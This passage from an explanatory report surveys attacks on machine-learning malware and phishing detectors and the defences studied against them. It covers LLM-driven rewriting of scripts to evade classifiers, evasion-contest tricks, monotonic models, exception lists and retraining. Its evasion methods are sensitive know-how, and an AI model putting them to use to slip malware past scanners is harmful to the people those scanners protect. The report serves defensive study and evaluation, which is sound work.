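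Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, published in December 2024, gives a much fuller account of an attack on the company's malicious-JavaScript detector. A language model rewrote malicious scripts in stages. At each stage, the team tried several kinds of rewriting, used a simulation to discard any version whose behaviour had changed, and kept the version with the lowest score. The method changed the detector's verdict to "benign" for 88% of a few hundred scripts.

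Unit 42 gives the scores for one phishing script. The last column converts them to log-odds, as in the Chrome example:

| Version | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99999976 | 15.2 |
| After the first rewrite | 0.99843687 | 6.5 |
| After the second | About 0.91 | 2.3 |
| After the third | 0.0076 | −4.9 |

Unit 42 calls the effect of the first rewrite "very slight". It lowered the score the least of the three, but its effect was the largest when measured in log-odds.

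The rewritten script also evaded other companies' scanners. Thirteen vendors on VirusTotal had detected the original, but none detected the final version, even four days later.

The team then created 10,000 rewritten samples from phishing scripts dating from 2021 or earlier, and retrained the detector on them. Its detection rate on real scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10%, though Unit 42 doesn't say whether this means ten percentage points or a tenth of the old rate. This is useful evidence because the test used later attacks by real criminals. But Unit 42 doesn't report running the rewriting attack on the retrained detector, so it is unclear how far the 88% would have fallen.

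### CrowdStrike and Gmail

CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* describes a training method meant to protect neural networks against text added to the end of a program. A CrowdStrike researcher was due to present the method in October 2019, three months after the Cylance bypass.

By 2023 CrowdStrike had automated its attacks. *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes the system, which can generate millions of altered programs that still run, for instance by adding a megabyte of random English words or sections of clean code. As the company added more of these programs to the training data, detection on a selected set of files rose from 80% to 90% at a fixed false-positive rate.

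That halved the number of missed files. But CrowdStrike had chosen the files to resemble real-world samples, and it doesn't state how many there were or what the false-positive rate was. The improvement would matter much less to a commercial product at a false-positive rate of 1% than at one in 100,000.

Nasr et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, worked with Google's engineers on a defence that Google has since deployed in Gmail's classifier. Against the defended model, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This result is useful because it covers both the attacker's effort and the remaining risk. A 20% success rate is still high if the attacker can try repeatedly.

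### Contests open to outsiders

Security companies have also asked outsiders to attack models in the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which began in 2019. According to UFPR, a Brazilian university team that took part, contestants in the first year received 50 malicious programs and full copies of three models. They earned a point each time a program got past a model and still behaved as before in a sandbox, up to a maximum of 150. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports that the company's chief product officer scored a provisional 133.

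The Microsoft-sponsored 2020 contest showed why the sandbox check matters. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* explains that a bug made the system accept every altered program during the last five days, even those that crashed. The organisers had already picked Ryan Reeves as the winner when they noticed the bug. First place went instead to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Brazilian team, who had an advantage because they had built one of the three models they attacked.

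An organiser then scanned ten of the programs on VirusTotal. On average, 79% of the scanners detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' versions. When he simply packed the originals with a common archiving program, 53% detected them. Success against a contest model is therefore a poor guide to success against commercial scanners. In a more extreme example from Košťál and Jureček, one attack tool got 54% of its malware past EMBER but, on average, only 2.3% past commercial engines.

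In 2021 the contest added a phishing track, which Apruzzese and colleagues later studied. Four of the nine entrants got all ten pages past all seven models. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* explains that a page had to score below 0.1 to evade a model, and that each evasion earned one point, for a maximum of 70. The other five entrants scored 48, 40, 36, 4 and 3. Making more queries did not guarantee a higher score, as the entrant with 3 points made 110,222 and the winners made 320.

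The winners encoded each page as meaningless text, mixed in Bible verses to make the characters look more natural, and had the browser rebuild the page. Reeves, who came third on the scoreboard, hid his pages inside a large company's homepage that all seven models classified as safe. Both methods worked because the models analysed the code as it arrived, while a victim sees the page after the browser has rendered it. The models were also similar, differing mainly in how many features the organisers had protected against extreme values, so one trick could beat them all.

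For 2022 the organisers let the page rebuild itself before the models checked it, and trained some of the models on the rebuilt pages. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* says that the previous year's attempts no longer worked after this. The organisers also replaced the malware track with one on face recognition, in which contestants altered photos of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each celebrity for each of the other nine. This track reveals little about remote identity checks, because it had no liveness check and an altered photo could score well even if the changes were obvious.

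CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that the leading contestants in the malware contest got between 25 and 32 programs past all six models. The best models missed fewer than 180 of almost 90,000 submissions, or under 0.2%. That low rate is weak evidence of a strong defense, because most submissions were presumably failed trials that took contestants little effort. The models were also allowed false-positive rates of up to 1%, which is too high for a product any vendor could sell.

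### Malware that every scanner missed

Another way to test a detector is with malware that real products have missed. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a new version of the EMBER collection with a hard set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products detected each file. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) explains that the original collection had become so easy that it no longer showed whether a new method was better than an old one.

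The researchers trained a detector on 2.6 million files and tested it on newer files and on the hard set:

| Measure | Ordinary test files | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.997 | 0.954 |
| PR AUC | 0.997 | 0.572 |

*ROC AUC* is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random clean one. The detector got this order wrong 0.3% of the time on ordinary files and 4.6% on the hard set. *PR AUC* summarises, over all thresholds, how much malware the detector catches and what share of its alarms are correct.

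Some of the sharp fall in PR AUC comes from the mix of files. The ordinary test has 303,000 malicious files and 303,000 clean ones, while the hard test pairs only 6,315 malicious files with the same 303,000 clean ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, both tests would produce 3,030 false alarms. If the detector caught 94.5% of the malware in each, 99% of its alarms would be correct in the first test but only 66% in the second.

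The scarcity of malware can't explain the whole drop in PR AUC, however. The researchers also tested 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, with the same 303,000 clean files. Malware was even scarcer in that test, yet PR AUC was 0.899. The hard set therefore seems harder to detect than malware that is merely new.

Even so, the test may overstate how well detectors perform in use, where they always face malware newer than their training data. Raff and Kapoor (2026) found in *Trouble With Time* that only 605 of the hard set's 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the training period.

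The hard set also doesn't show that anybody disguised these files to fool a model, since the products may have missed them for other reasons. It excludes any malware that every product still missed on the later scan, because Joyce and colleagues labelled files with no detections as benign.

### What vendors leave out

Vendors' published results from their own exercises cover models, not complete products. Outflank's test of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint instead counted any alert from any part of the product as a failure for the attacker. A vendor could do the same and also record which component raised the alert, which outsiders usually can't see.

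Of the vendors' exercises described here, only Kaspersky's and the one on Gmail clearly report a new attack on a defended model, and Kaspersky's defences were experimental. Companies may well run more such tests in private and publish mainly the ones that went well.

Vendors can present even the results of outside evaluations selectively. Sophos advertises "100% detection" in MITRE's 2025 evaluation of security products. According to a footnote, the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run.

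Criminals can test more thoroughly than these publications do. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) adds that the attacker behind the ransomware-linked lab saved every test result and used it to improve the next version. The attacker later used the lab's output to deploy ransomware and steal data.

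## What do the cases show about how to design such products?

Vendors' exercises usually end with retraining on altered files, which teaches a detector to recognise attacks already tried. But several of the bypasses depended on how the product was designed. Cylance's model rated files as safer if they contained certain text, which anyone could add, and the Shanghai tax platform accepted whatever video the phone sent. Some of these faults have known remedies, but few people have tested the remedies against an attacker who knows about them.

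### Features that an attacker can add for free

In a *monotonic model*, added content can raise a file's score but never lower it. The simplest way to build one is to forbid negative weights. Suppose a detector has three features and blocks any file with a total above 0. Every file starts at −2. A block of nearly random bytes adds 2, and imports for opening network connections add 1. Text from a known video game subtracts 3 in an ordinary model and 0 in a monotonic one.

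| File | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|
| invoice.exe, the password stealer | +1, blocked | +1, blocked |
| invoice.exe with game text added | −2, passed | +1, blocked |
| A genuine online game | −2, passed | +1, blocked |

The game text no longer helps the attacker, but the monotonic model also blocks the genuine game, which contains compressed data and connects to a server. The vendor could let the game through by starting every file's score at −3.5, but invoice.exe would then pass too. Without counting evidence that a file is harmless, the vendor has to accept more false alarms or miss more malware.

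Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, compared an ordinary model with a monotonic one on 1.1 million programs. With about 1% of clean files wrongly flagged, the ordinary model detected 74.6% of malware and the monotonic one 61.9%. Part of the gap arose because the researchers dropped features that an attacker could easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about half of the original 200,000.

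Microsoft adopted the idea within months, putting its first monotonic models into the cloud service behind Defender's business antivirus in late 2018. It had three by the time it responded to the Cylance bypass in 2019. Microsoft said one of them "uniquely" blocked malware on about 200,000 devices a month, which presumably means no other model would have blocked it. It also called the models key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance.

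Microsoft acknowledged that monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds. It didn't give a false-alarm rate or describe a test of the game-text trick on Defender. Researchers have since got altered malware past Microsoft's antivirus, but their results don't show how those models scored it.

### Do monotonic models stop an informed attacker?

Monotonic models, in which adding content to a file can never make it look less malicious, help if they are truly monotonic and the attacker can only add content. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of two versions of a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, an ordinary one and one made monotonic by allowing no negative weights. By adding an unused section to each file, the attacker got 95.4% of malware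 past the ordinary version but only 0.6% past the monotonic one.

The network filled the unused space after short files with padding. The 0.6% revealed that it had learned to treat this padding as weak evidence of malware, probably because the malware in its training data tended to be smaller than the clean files. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence.

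The same researchers built spam filters on two collections of email. Adding seven well-chosen words got every spam message past the ordinary filter for one collection, and four words were enough for the other. No added word could help a message get past the monotonic versions of the filters.

The newest test, in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), used 224,965 Android apps. Simulated attackers added up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each malicious one.

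The test covered 12 existing detectors, 11 ordinary and one monotonic. An attacker who knew the model got at least 95% of detected malware past ten of the ordinary detectors and 64% past the eleventh, but got none past the monotonic detector or the monotonic ones the researchers built.

| Study | Task and measure | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Windows malware, detection rate | 74.6% | 61.9% |
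| Fleshman and colleagues | Windows malware, accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam from 2006, accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam from 2007, accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android malware, F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

*F1* is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. The last row compares two versions of the researchers' own design. Other designs lost between 18% and 65% of their F1 when made monotonic.

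Forbidding negative weights doesn't help if added content can lower a feature's value. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) trained networks on EMBER's features, which include the share of each byte value in a file. If a suspicious byte value makes up 10% of a 1 MB file, adding 1 MB of other bytes cuts its share to 5%. The monotonic network, which had no negative weights, resisted attack on 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network. With 40 hand-picked features whose values are hard to reduce, no attack succeeded against the monotonic network, but its ROC AUC was only 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

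A monotonic network also failed in the 2019 evasion contest, where contestants had full copies of the models. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (*Shallow Security*, 2019) got all 50 malicious programs past it by packing each inside a new program and adding data from clean files. They describe the network's last step as a softmax, which makes the benign and malicious scores compete. The softmax may explain the failure, because Fleshman and colleagues had warned that forbidding negative weights offers little protection when a network uses one. The network also flagged 88% of the clean programs in a fresh copy of Windows, but the version that allowed negative weights flagged 71%, so forbidding them did not cause most of the false alarms.

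Even a correctly built monotonic model can't stop an attacker who removes or hides the suspicious parts. The AI agents in *BypassGym* wrote new programs to carry their malicious code, so they weren't limited to adding content.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes a milder rule, which limits how far easily changed features can lower a file's score. An attacker who changes those features can then get a borderline file past the classifier, but not one with strong evidence against it.

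### Exceptions that an attacker can imitate

Monotonic models make exception lists more necessary, because nothing in a genuine game can lower its malware score. Herzog and colleagues found that when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, for 32% of their malware samples at least one harmless app had every suspicious feature that the malware had. A monotonic model can't block such malware without blocking the harmless app too. The share fell to 3% when the detector could use every feature.

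The safest exceptions depend on something an attacker can't copy. Cylance's list exempted files that resembled a known program, whereas a digital signature shows who released a file. Incer and colleagues trusted only signers that had signed at least 100 clean programs and no malware in their data, and they checked the list by hand. Their model treated the lack of such a signature as suspicious, so an attacker gained nothing by signing malware with a new key.

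Trusting every valid signature would give much weaker protection. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated real businesses to obtain certificates, and says that the ransomware LockerGoga carried a valid signature. A list based on each signer's history would exclude a newly created front company, but not a criminal who stole a trusted company's key. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't get a trusted signature and didn't test that assumption.

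Exceptions can also affect the model. If a vendor adds exempted programs to the training data, the model may learn to trust anything similar, as Skylight Cyber suspected had happened at Cylance. Keeping exceptions in a list separate from the model would avoid this, but the vendor would have to maintain the list as programs change. Narrowing the list isn't always enough. After Palo Alto Networks removed broad exceptions from Cortex XDR, Chester found a smaller one that he could still use.

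### One layer with the final say

If a file scanner and a behaviour monitor each miss 10% of malware, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(scanner misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the scanner missed)

If a scanner and a monitor each miss 10% of malware and their errors are independent, 1% (0.10 × 0.10) will get past both. But if both rely on the same features, malware that evades one will usually evade the other. If the monitor misses 95% of what the scanner misses, 9.5% will get past both, so adding the monitor lowers the miss rate by only half a percentage point.

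Incer and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. They combined a monotonic model that detected 56% of malware with an ordinary one that detected 69%, and blocked a file if either flagged it. If the models' errors had been independent, the pair would have detected about 86% of malware, but it detected only 73%. The ordinary model missed 31% of all malware but 61% of the malware that the monotonic model missed. The false alarm rate also rose, from 0.56% and 0.79% for the separate models to 1.10% for the pair.

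Even if an attacker adds enough harmless content to defeat the ordinary model completely, the monotonic model should still catch its 56%. But the pair provides this protection only if either model can block a file alone. Microsoft feeds its models' results into another model that makes the combined decision, and doesn't say whether that model is also monotonic. If it isn't, harmless content could still outweigh a monotonic model's warning.

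*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector with several layers, any of which could block a file. It included models trained on different features, a monotonic model, signatures, and a monitor for suspicious series of queries. The detector won the defenders' part of the 2020 evasion contest, although a few attacks that disguised the malware's code succeeded.

The contest is better evidence than a test by the designers, because the attackers were independent and some practised on their own copies of EMBER, which used some of the same features as the detector. But the attackers saw only verdicts and weren't told how the defence worked. The query monitor also wouldn't help against someone testing a product on an offline computer.

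Combining different models can also protect the training data. Parikh (2018) reports in *Protecting the Protector*, a set of Microsoft slides, that a combination of models removed attack traffic from the training data.

### Models left unchanged

Cylance retrained its models only about every six months. Incer and colleagues measured how much such delays can degrade a model by comparing an ordinary model trained on data up to March 2013 with models trained just before each later test. False-alarm rates are in brackets.

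| Test began | Trained in March 2013 | Newly trained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 71.1% detected (1.7%) | 85.0% detected (0.8%) |
| November 2013 | 67.5% (5.7%) | 73.7% (0.9%) |
| February 2014 | 58.0% (9.6%) | 69.3% (1.1%) |
| June 2014 | 46.6% (3.8%) | 76.9% (0.9%) |

The old model missed more malware and raised several times as many false alarms. Changes in both malware and ordinary software were enough to cause this, without an attacker targeting the model.

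Retraining gives only limited protection against deliberate evasion. Google retrained Chrome's phishing model daily, yet Lei and colleagues got every test page past it without knowing the current weights. Seven months of antivirus updates lowered the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack by only about seven percentage points.

Herzog and colleagues tested retraining against an attacker who adapted to it. Each month, a simulated analyst labelled the 400 apps that a detector classified with the least confidence, and the detector was retrained on them. The attacker then altered new malware to evade the updated detector. For one detector, based on reinforcement learning, the evasion rate was 26%, compared with 100% when the altered apps never entered its training data. The rate was still 100% for another detector and 97% for a third.

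A more careful attacker kept altering each app until the detector was confident it was harmless, so that the analyst would be unlikely to see it. This raised the evasion rate against some detectors, in one case from 83% to 91%, but lowered it against others. Choosing some files for review at random would make this tactic less reliable.

### Input that nobody checks

Cylance's scoring code read text at the end of a program file, even though Windows ignored that text when it ran the program. Quiring and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch with a detector that flagged files that had too much material after the end of the program, data in normally empty gaps, or duplicate sections. One of the detector's models ignored anything beyond the part of the file that Windows would load.

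These checks make an attack harder, but someone who knows about them can adapt. The 60 KB of game text that worked on Cylance would be about 6% of a 1 MB program, which might be too little to trigger a check. An attacker could also put the text in a part that Windows loads but the program never uses, and Fleshman and colleagues note that a detector can't always tell whether a section is used. In the contest, the checks helped against attackers who hadn't been told about them.

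For face checks, the equivalent is to verify that the video came from the phone's camera, which takes more than looking for signs of tampering.

### The case for designing around the model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should improve the system around a model before trying to make the model itself robust. Raff, who works for CrowdStrike, has worked on robust models himself and helped develop the non-negative networks described above.

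Their argument starts with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. The model loses the A × p correct answers it would otherwise have given on those inputs. A robust model avoids that loss but gives up some accuracy, z, on everything. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, before counting any extra cost of training it.

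Fleshman and colleagues' monotonic malware network lost 4.7 points. It would be worthwhile by this formula only if attacks made up at least 5% of inputs. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

Raff and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to reduce the risk. A company can require a credit card or security key to use the model, add rules that are hard to get around, or retrain the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working. In the Chinese tax case, they suggest that people should have registered in person and received a cryptographic key, so that a fake face alone would have been useless. They think Proofpoint didn't need a robust model because the researchers had not attacked the rest of its filter, though this relies on Proofpoint's own account.

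The argument is persuasive for a model that requires a login and has few attackers. It fits antivirus software less well, and Raff and colleagues make an exception for Cylance. Because anyone could get the product and study it at home, they consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies.

A company may also be unable to estimate its rate of missed attacks in advance, which their formula requires. The rate can jump when somebody publishes a universal bypass, as Skylight Cyber did when it released its list of strings. The training costs they cite, 100 to more than 1,000 times those of an ordinary model, are also for other kinds of robust model. Fleshman and colleagues needed only a simple constraint on the weights, and a vendor can run a monotonic model beside an ordinary one instead of choosing between them.

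Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions to find out how common attacks are. If analysts examined 300 inputs and found no attacks, the company could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 1% of all inputs. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 inputs. Both figures assume that the analysts would recognise any attack in the sample.
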